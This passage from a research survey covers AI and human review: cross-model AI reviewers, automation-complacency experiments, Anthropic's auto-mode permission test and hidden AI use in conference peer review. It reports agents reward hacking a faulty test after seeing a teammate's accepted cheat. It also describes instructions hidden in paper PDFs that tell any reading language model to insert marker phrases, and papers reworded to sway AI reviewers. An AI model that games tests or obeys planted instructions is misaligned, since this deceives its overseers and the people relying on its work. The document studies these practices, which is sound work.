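| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex fixed most of its own failures, so its errors as a reviewer differed considerably from its errors as a writer. Claude's ten failures were harder to fix, and Codex did no better on them than Claude had. Codex also broke many more working programs than Claude did. Claude, the better programmer, was therefore the better reviewer of both models' drafts. A fix doesn't always mean that the reviewer spotted the fault, though, because a reviewer who rewrites a program may get it right by luck on the second attempt.

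*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One Claude review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than a Claude model at reviewing Claude's work. This is a small study by one author, who excluded one set of same-model reviews because it might not have been raw model output.

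Running the same model again probably adds more when the reviewer has to list problems than when it only has to give a verdict. Song asked for lists of problems, and only about half of the errors that two Claude sessions found appeared in both lists. Shen and colleagues asked for verdicts, and Opus gave the same verdict as before on all 20 of the Django changes they reran. With such a small sample, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Still, a reviewer who uses the same model as the author and asks only whether a change is safe is likely to get the same answer the author got.

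Choosing a second model from another family may do little to reduce the faults that both models miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on simple true or false claims and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the models' judgements. Much of this overlap comes from how often each model errs on its own, and a more different partner may also be less accurate. A team choosing a second AI reviewer would do better to measure which faults each candidate catches in changes the first reviewer passed than to choose by brand.

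### Agents that see each other's verdicts

Approvals from several AI agents can also depend on each other because the agents read the same records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When a shared record held only honest work by teammates, 4% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% when it held a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The mark itself had an effect, since adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

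Vaid's agents wrote code but didn't approve it, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about approvals. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later AI reviewers could see the conclusions of earlier ones and merely confirmed them. If five agents approve a change and four of them have read the first one's verdict, the five approvals may provide little more evidence than one. Hiding earlier verdicts would remove this kind of dependence, but it wouldn't prevent errors that come from similar training.

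### The case for AI review

An AI reviewer can be worth using even if it is worse than a careful expert, because careful experts never see most work. A person who has time to read only half of the changes, and catches 60% of the faults in those, catches 30% of the faults overall. In Shen and colleagues' test, Haiku caught 49% of some difficult faults for less than a cent per review, so a team could afford to run it on everything. A model's reviews also don't get worse from boredom by the two hundredth change of the week, and they will cover the parts of a paper that most of Shah's 79 reviewers apparently didn't comment on.

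Models can skim too, which weakens the case on attention. At the low effort setting, Opus handled 18 of the 90 Django changes without any of the reasoning it normally produces before answering. It approved all 18, and 6 of them were wrong. Its catch rate at that setting was only 33%. A team that picks the cheapest setting and never revisits the choice can end up with a reviewer that approves changes without properly checking them.

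AI reviewers can also produce many unhelpful comments. Chowdhury and colleagues studied 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed. In 60% of them, no more than three in ten comments raised a substantial problem, though the researchers identified such comments partly by keywords, a rough method. They also found that projects merged fewer of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, but this doesn't show whether the AI missed more faults.

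The strongest objection is still that models share errors, and it becomes stronger when authors know that a model will judge their work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording papers could raise their scores from AI reviewers without changing the science, and that the effect could carry over from one model to another. If an editor adds a second AI reviewer as a safeguard, the same wording may sway both.

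## Experiments on people who check machines

In the invented project, a human reader catches 60% of the faulty changes that an AI check lets through, and knowing about the check doesn't change how carefully the person reads. Psychologists were testing assumptions like these long before language models existed, mostly in simulated cockpits, and found that people notice far fewer faults when a machine is also supposed to notice them.

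### Complacency in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a PC-based flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. The software's catch rate stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had a constant catch rate were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people noticed failures very well, however reliable the software was.

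The same group had described the method more fully in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which reports a smaller experiment with 24 adults. Every ten minutes, 16 malfunctions occurred, and the software fixed either 14 or 9 of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. Everyone knew that the software was not fully reliable, although the experimenters also told them to focus on the other two tasks. Participants whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose software stayed equally reliable throughout never got near that level.

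In these experiments, people stopped watching the machine when it behaved predictably and they had other things to do. It made no significant difference whether the unchanging software missed 2 or 7 of 16 malfunctions, which doesn't fit the simple idea that people stop watching because a machine is nearly always right. However, with 24 people spread over four versions of the test, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

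Most code reviewers also have other work, as developers with their own programs to write. Someone who only reviews code might do considerably better. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, also concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It found that experts are prone to it and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

The experiments above compared different kinds of software. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured what people notice without an aid. In it, 80 students flew a similar simulated flight with 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18, so the aid cut the catch rate from 97% to 59%.

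Those six events are like the faults that reach a human reviewer after an AI check has missed them. If a team measures how often its reviewers catch faults in work no AI has checked, it could badly overestimate how many of the AI's misses they would find.

On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and the gauges showed that it was wrong. Although the students knew that the gauges were always accurate, they followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter followed it every time, and only one student never did. Too much faith in the aid didn't cause this automation bias, since the students thought its prompts and recommendations were about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Reminding reviewers that AI makes mistakes may therefore do little good.

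The aid was still useful. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They did better on the many events it handled well and worse on the few it got wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much damage mistakes on those few events can do, which an average score doesn't show.

### Does a better machine make people lazier?

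Skitka's students took part for course credit, whereas Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested professionals who had money at stake. He hired 181 recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, to decide which applicants for a software job were good enough at maths to interview. He built the 44 CVs from an international survey whose participants had taken a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The rest had a tool that recommended a decision on each applicant. Depending on the recruiter, the tool was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and each recruiter knew how accurate theirs was.

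Dell'Acqua expected the 85% tool to produce worse decisions than the 75% tool. He reasoned, like Huang and colleagues, that once a tool is good enough, people no longer find it worthwhile to check its output. His model also assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the answer right.

The table gives estimates from his regressions for the 32 CVs that followed a practice round.

| Tool | Recruiters matched its advice | Recruiters were right | Seconds per CV |
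|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters spent about ten seconds longer on each CV with the 75% tool than with no tool, and they were much less likely to follow its advice. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool, so the worse tool seems to have made people suspicious, rather than the better tool making them less attentive.

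The evidence that the worse tool led to better decisions is weak. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. The 75% group also scored higher on a measure that included how confident recruiters were in each decision, but that difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time recruiters spent but not for their accuracy.

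The economist's model also fails on an important point, because real recruiters who make an effort are often wrong. Working alone, they judged only 72% of the CVs correctly. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85%-accurate tool would have done far better by copying it. He also doubts that the tools' accuracy explains the results. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some", and they may have reacted to this wording. They saw the tool work on only eight practice CVs, over which the two tools would differ by less than one mistake on average.

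Because each decision was a yes or a no, we can estimate what the overrides achieved. On 100 CVs, the 85% tool makes 15 mistakes. Recruiters overrode it about 26 times and ended up with 74 right answers, so they must have corrected about 8 of its mistakes and changed about 18 of its correct answers to wrong ones. The overrides lowered the accuracy of the final decisions, but they still contained information about where the tool was wrong. The chance that the tool was wrong was about 30% when a recruiter disagreed with it, twice the usual rate, and about 10% when a recruiter agreed. An employer could use the disagreements to decide which CVs deserve a second look, without giving the recruiter the final decision.

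### 1,053 people and one dangerous command each

Anthropic has run a much larger test of the kind of approval that users of AI agents give all day. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. In "auto mode", a separate automated check decides instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated check's decisions on the same commands.

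| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. If either could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

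The person adds so little partly because people and software tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check also blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 it allowed. If their misses had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Unlike Skitka's students, who relied on their aid, these testers were not relying on the automated check. People who know that software has already cleared a command may look even less carefully.

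By Bayes' rule, approvals like these are almost no evidence that a command the automated check has already allowed is safe. If 1% of such commands were dangerous, a person's approval would lower that to 0.95% at best, and only if people never stopped a harmless command. If they stopped 5% of harmless commands, the same share as dangerous ones, their approval wouldn't change the risk. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers in this experiment, so we can't tell whether their approvals carried any information.

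It gives none for the automated check in this experiment either. The check evidently doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company using auto mode, included a block. But we can't compare people and software properly without knowing how often each would have stopped the same harmless commands.

The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue probably explains much of the drop. But people who click through quickly may also see more requests in a session, so more of the testers who met the dangerous command late may have been careless ones. Knowing whether Anthropic chose at random when the command appeared would help to settle this, but the company doesn't say.

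The result may also not fully apply to ordinary work, because the testers were using a test environment rather than their own computers and projects, and had less to lose from a bad command. They may also have assumed that nobody would let them do real damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. An independent repetition that also scored harmless commands would be very useful.

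Even if people working on their own machines caught three times the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers caught, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for routine commands and that users approve 97% of requests in practice, so a tester had little reason to expect a dangerous one.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible, because people might look much harder at a rare request they know is important than at the fiftieth routine one, though the experiment didn't test this. Because attention may differ in this way, the experiment's 5% is also a poor estimate of how much a reviewer would catch if they spent an hour on a pull request.

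### Do people defer more to machines than to colleagues?

Reviewers also defer to other people, so some of what looks like automation bias could be ordinary deference to whoever gave a judgment first. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separate the two with an experiment on 1,339 Greek teachers. They showed each teacher a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, and the fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. They randomly assigned teachers to read that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

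When the fair mark was 8, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points away from it if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference.

The teachers therefore corrected an AI's mistake less than a colleague's, but only when the proposed mark was too harsh. The label also mattered less than the proposed mark. The 5 was 3 points from the fair mark, and teachers corrected only about half of that error even when they thought a colleague had proposed the 5. They could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on the list. Some may have had their own reasons to mark differently, but many seem to have started from the 5 and adjusted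 too little.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent. But in both versions, the teachers rated the supposed colleague's ability above the AI's, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been partly justifying a decision they had already made.

Other professionals rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also overrode their tool on about 15% of the CVs, even though it was right more than 99% of the time, so nearly all of those overrides must have been mistakes.

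The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's predictions as independent when they were not, much like counting two approvals from one model as two checks. Because of such errors, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either a radiologist or the AI should usually handle a case alone, rather than a radiologist with AI help.

The difference may come from the tasks. A radiologist or recruiter has to produce a judgement, and people are often reluctant to give up a judgement they have formed. Skitka's students mostly had to react to events while busy with something else, and going along with the aid saved them from checking. Approving a change is more like the students' task, because a reviewer can approve it without forming a view of their own.

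People who check a machine's work may defer to it less if they form their own view before seeing the machine's. Some evidence from medicine supports this. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Many code review tools also show the AI's view first, by putting its summary at the top of the page.

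Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75% tool but gained less from the near-perfect one, apparently because they overrode both tools more freely. The AI label had a clear effect on the Greek teachers with postgraduate degrees and on those who felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on the others. These group differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to think a team can avoid the problem by choosing reviewers who know AI well.

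### Lost attention and lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who leave the work to an AI agent get less practice at weighing evidence and understanding the situation in front of them, and so become less able to judge what the agent does. Unlike lapsed attention, a lost skill doesn't return after a break, and reviewers who have lost the skill to find faults will miss them even when trying hard.

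This position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of what it cites concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who check AI's work. For example, it cites early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity, which doesn't show whether they had become worse at spotting a bad essay. The paper also describes experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but a developer can take them without having lost any ability.

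The cockpit experiments can't settle the question, because participants had learned the task that day and had little skill to lose. In another of the 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the software for ten, and then take it back. Participants did not do significantly worse after the break. This is mildly reassuring about short breaks, but each group had only six people, and the researchers said longer spells of automation might have different effects.

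Habits of inattention outlasted the conditions that produced them. In the experiment with 24 adults, the experimenters switched off the monitoring software for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with unchanging software then caught more malfunctions than before, but fewer than people whose software had varied.

There is good evidence that reviewers' attention falls within a session. Lasting loss of skill from overseeing agents is a reasonable worry, but there is much less evidence for it, since the sessions in these experiments lasted a few hours at most. To show it, researchers would have to test reviewers without AI before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with similar people who had kept reviewing unaided.

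Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case for beginners, who may never acquire the skill if an agent does the work from the start. Delegating the check itself also seems more dangerous than overseeing an agent. Someone who reads an agent's code carefully all day is at least practising how to read code, while someone who pastes it into a chatbot and signs the result gets no such practice and is later less able to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

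### Handing over the whole check

All these experiments showed people a machine's work or advice and recorded what they decided. None let them do what a busy reviewer can do, which is give the whole job to a model in private and sign the answer. Some participants may have done this anyway. The Greek teachers answered an online survey, and nearly half of those asked said they used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. If a few pasted the exercise into a chatbot, the study recorded the chatbot's answers as expert judgement.

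Dell'Acqua came closest to measuring delegation. His website recorded how long recruiters spent on each CV and how many times they clicked to open parts of it, which would identify anyone who copied the recommendation without opening anything. He reports averages, so a few recruiters may have done this, but it can't have been common. Recruiters with the near-perfect tool could have got almost every answer right by copying it, yet they still clicked about eight times per CV, as often as recruiters with no tool.

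This doesn't fit well with the model by Huang and colleagues described earlier, in which workers hand over either all of a task or none of it. The recruiters with the near-perfect tool had every reason to hand over all of it, but they used the tool and still did some of the work themselves. Perhaps they felt they were being paid to read CVs.

Researchers could test delegation directly by giving participants a button that sends an item to a model and letting them submit its verdict as their own. The experimenters would know who had pressed the button and could include faults that the model misses. Anyone who always copied the model would catch none of those faults, so the experiment would show how much information was lost each time someone pressed the button. Researchers could also vary the time saved, the penalty for missing a fault, and whether other participants could see who had delegated,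 to learn what makes people more likely to delegate.

Such experiments would not show how common hidden delegation is at work, because the temptation to delegate is different there. Dell'Acqua hired his recruiters for an hour at a fixed rate, so they earned nothing extra by finishing early. A developer with 200 pull requests to review can save days by handing them to a model, and colleagues want the reviews done quickly.

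## Peer review: a randomized trial and three ways of counting hidden AI use

Scientific peer review is the best-measured case of undisclosed delegation to AI. Reviewers agree to written rules about AI before they start, then submit a score and about a page of reasons, which researchers can examine for signs of AI. A large machine-learning conference collects tens of thousands of reviews in a few weeks, enough for a randomized trial.

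These reviewers study AI for a living, so they may use it more readily than an auditor or a doctor would. The evidence is also limited because there is no correct answer to check a review against, which makes it much easier to count AI use than to find out whether it makes reviews worse.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences soon after ChatGPT came out.

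### The ICML trial

Kim and colleagues ran a trial during the 2026 review process of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Each reviewer of ordinary research papers worked under one of two policies. The no-AI policy banned language models at every stage, apart from accidental use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own writing. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or for an outline or draft of the review. Under both policies, reviewers were fully responsible for what they submitted.

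Authors could insist on the no-AI policy and reviewers could state a preference, so the organizers randomized only where nobody objected. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they randomly moved 1,686 to the no-AI policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. They also randomly assigned willing reviewers, 1,008 to the no-AI policy and 912 to the permissive one. Kim and colleagues then compared the two groups' reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

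The policies made almost no difference to the verdicts. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved to the no-AI policy and 26.5% of those it had left under the permissive one. Average scores on a 1-to-6 scale were 3.31 and 3.32. When reviewers from the two groups judged the same paper, their scores differed by an average of 0.002 points, and their stated confidence differed just as little.

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5% to 7% longer. In the comparison of papers, they also got slightly better ratings from area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers and recommend a decision. The difference was 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and length seemed to explain about half of it. The comparison of reviewers showed no difference in rated quality.

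### Three counts of forbidden use

Many reviewers did not follow their policy. Estimates of how many vary enormously with the method.

| Measure | No-AI policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing hidden markers | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported any AI use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews a classifier did not call human-written (randomized reviewers) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

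To create the markers, the organizers hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model that read the file to put two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. This method detects one kind of breach, in which a model reads the paper and the review includes text the model wrote. It isn't designed to count people who asked a model to explain a proof or tidy a paragraph, though the no-AI policy banned those uses too.

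The 1.5% is also a share of reviews, while the survey's 22.5% is a share of reviewers. A fairer comparison is just under 5%, because 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers on the no-AI policy submitted the flagged reviews.

ICML sent out the anonymous survey after the decisions. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the no-AI policy, 165 admitted using a model in some way. Among all the surveyed reviewers who used AI, the most common purposes were polishing their own text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%), so many of the 165 may have broken the rule without having a model evaluate the paper for them.

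The 22.5% figure probably understates breaches. The organizers didn't invite the reviewers they had caught, and including them would raise it to about 26%. Some people also won't admit a breach even anonymously. Fewer than one in ten reviewers responded, and ICML's most highly rated reviewers were more likely to respond than others, although adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

The permissive group's answers are better evidence about delegation, because its policy allowed some AI use but not for judging the paper. Of 425 reviewers, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly banned. About 24% had a model brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. In addition, 41% used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. Reviewers who explained their breaches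 often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed.

For the third count, Kim and colleagues ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified only 48.2% of the reviews from the randomized no-AI group as human-written. Even among reviewers who had asked for the no-AI policy, the figure was 59.0%. But the classification is based on wording, so it doesn't show who formed the judgement. A reviewer may have read the paper closely and used a model to fix the English.

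The permissive group provides a rough check on the classifier, since its members had no reason to hide permitted uses. In the survey, 91.5% of them reported using a model. If about three quarters of those used it to polish their text, as AI users did overall, then a model polished roughly two thirds of their reviews, which is close to the classifier's 65%. Under the no-AI policy, though, the classifier's 52% is about twice what the survey suggests, even with the caught reviewers added back. The survey should if anything give the higher figure, because someone who used a model for one review out of five counts as a user. Most likely, many people who broke the rule either didn't admit it or didn't answer the survey.

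About 84% of reviewers who used AI said they had checked the model's output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they would defend every substantive claim in their reviews. These answers deserve some caution because earlier research by Shah found no link between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews, as Kim and colleagues note. One reviewer admitted that the model might sometimes have changed their final judgement.

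### Enforcement and the dispute over hidden prompts

ICML acted only on reviews that contained the markers and fell under the no-AI policy. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report that the conference found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use AI, and deleted them after a person had checked each one. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers submitted to the same conference, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because they had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, and stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

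If about 26% of reviewers on the no-AI policy broke it, ICML caught fewer than one in five of them. The classifier would have flagged far more, but it's too error-prone to justify punishing anyone. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on reviews from before ChatGPT and on AI-written or AI-polished versions. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, though some of those may have been in its training data. But it labelled as AI-generated 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations.

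The markers are therefore better evidence against an individual, and the classifier is more useful for estimating the total. Shah has a stake in this comparison because he oversaw scientific integrity at ICML, helped develop the markers, and is an author of both studies. But the difference in false alarms is large enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting him.

NeurIPS also hid prompts in its papers in 2026, and some reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sara Atito of the University of Surrey argued that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure. Shah replied that researchers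 had shown "overwhelming support" for the approach at ICML because they were tired of people pasting in AI reviews.

Auer's point about trust has some merit, but authors also need to trust reviewers to keep their promises. His practical complaint is stronger. When he first noticed a hidden prompt, he assumed the authors had planted it to win a good review, and he rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have realized that the authors weren't responsible. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalize the papers.

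Many respondents to the ICML survey doubted that a conference could enforce any rule on AI use. Some proposed instead holding reviewers accountable for the quality of the reviews they sign. Others wanted the conference to provide its own model and keep logs, which would at least record what each reviewer asked it.

### Did AI use change the verdicts?

The trial doesn't show that delegation is harmless, even though AI use was common and the average score barely changed with the policy. It compared policies, not reviews with and without AI. The classifier labeled 48.2% of reviews human-written under the no-AI policy and 35.4% under the permissive one. By that measure, the policy changed only about 13 in every 100 reviews, and the other 87 diluted any effect on the average score.

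Kim and colleagues don't estimate the effect on those 13 reviews, but we can roughly calculate a range for it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. If the whole difference came from 12.8% of the reviews, dividing both ends by 0.128 gives a range from about −0.52 to 0.55 for each affected review. AI use could therefore have raised or lowered those scores by about half a point on a six-point scale without the trial detecting it.

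This assumes that the policy affected scores only through AI use that the classifier can detect, that nobody used more AI because of the ban, and that 12.8 points is the true gap. That figure was estimated from about 500 reviews per group, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from 7 to 19 points. If it is 7 points, the range widens to about one point either way.

The range narrows if we count milder kinds of help. The two groups' reported AI use differed by 69 percentage points in the survey, and dividing by that difference gives a range of only 0.1 points either way. The 69 is probably too high, because people under the no-AI policy under-reported their use. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that having a model explain a paper has little effect on average scores, but much weaker evidence about heavier use.

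Comparing papers gives a narrower range than comparing reviewers, from about 0.1 points lower to 0.2 points higher per affected review. But it isolates the policy's effect less well, because the reviewers also differed. Papers that the organizers moved to the no-AI policy went only to reviewers working under that policy, some of whom had asked for it.

We also can't learn from the trial about reviewers whose behaviour the policy didn't change. According to the classifier, about half of the reviews involved AI even under the ban. Reviewers who would use AI under either policy don't contribute to the difference between the groups, and they probably include those who delegate the most.

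Delegation could make scores less accurate without changing their average. Suppose careful reviewers give a sound paper 5 and a flawed one 2, while reviewers who delegate assign the same two marks at random. Both groups average 3.5, but only the first group's scores help anyone choose between the papers. The spread of scores at ICML was also similar under both policies, which is some evidence against AI making every paper look middling, but it doesn't show that the high marks went to the right papers. To check that, researchers would need papers with known faults, as in Shah's test.

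The area chairs' quality ratings can't fill this gap, because area chairs favoured long reviews. Their ratings were 0.20 points higher for each extra 1,000 characters. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

Of the 160 area chairs in the survey, 75 said they too had used a model for their duties, and nearly half of those who gave details had used it to combine the reviewers' views. ICML had given them no specific guidance on this. An author can therefore receive a decision based on a model's summary of reviews that models partly wrote, with a person's name attached at each stage.

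An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), did find an effect on scores. It examined 28,028 public reviews from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. The estimate used GPTZero's classifier and subtracted its false alarm rate on reviews from before ChatGPT. Among reviews of the same paper, the AI-assisted ones gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale.

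They also compared pairs of similar papers that had the same number of reviews and identical scores from all but one reviewer. The remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Among borderline papers, those with the AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. A small average difference in scores can apparently matter a lot to authors whose papers are near the acceptance threshold.

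Nobody assigned AI to these reviewers at random, though, so lenient or less careful reviewers may have been more likely to use it. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. ICML's randomization accounts for both, but its result doesn't contradict the earlier one. A difference of 0.14 on ICLR's scale corresponds to about 0.08 on ICML's, well within half a point. The models reviewers used had also changed a lot in two years.

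### Two detectors at ICLR 2026

For its 2026 conference, ICLR let reviewers use AI but required them to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that Pangram's detector had classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and had found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. The 21% figure spread widely, but Pangram sells the detector, and a different detector produced a very different result.

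*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks at a review's content as well as its wording. Several models review the same paper, and the detector measures how closely their points match those in the review under test. Models tend to raise the same points as each other, while people's points vary more, even after a model has polished their writing.

Duarte and colleagues ran both detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers.

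| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, with AI editing | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Sem-Detect's estimate that 5% of reviews were fully AI-generated is probably too low. In tests with models not used in its training, it detected only about two thirds of such reviews, and correcting for that would give 7% or 8%. It also misclassified about 35% of purely human reviews as AI-edited, so its 34% estimate for human-written reviews is probably too low as well.

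Saha and colleagues warn that Pangram's 21% probably includes reviews in which AI did only part of the work, so it may be too high. But polishing alone can't explain it. Even if every ICLR reviewer had written their own review and then had a model polish it, only about 3% of reviews would have been falsely labeled at an error rate of 3.1%. Saha and colleagues did find that false labels were more likely when careless polishing prompts let the model add new content.

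Much of the gap between the two detectors' results may come from reviews in which a person supplied a few points and a model wrote the rest. Whether that counts as delegation depends on how the person arrived at those points, and no detector can determine that from the text.

Reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Emi argues from this that many reviewers delegated their judgement as well as their writing, since average scores would be the same if AI had only reworded people's opinions. He may be right, but reviewers who use AI heavily could also be more lenient to begin with, or have reviewed easier papers.

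After complaints about poor reviews, ICLR announced that reviewers would face consequences for false claims and made-up references in anything they posted, whether or not a model had written it. It then ran two detectors on every review. If both judged a review to be entirely AI-generated, the conference told the area chair, who could take this into account when looking for low-quality reviews. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* explains that ICLR did not punish reviewers for AI use alone because it did not want to penalize people who had made reasonable judgements and used a model to help with the writing.

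This protects careful reviewers who get help with their English, whereas ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise, regardless of how good their reviews were. But it depends on area chairs noticing poor reviews, and AI-written reviews are often long and detailed enough to look thorough.

### AI feedback on human reviews

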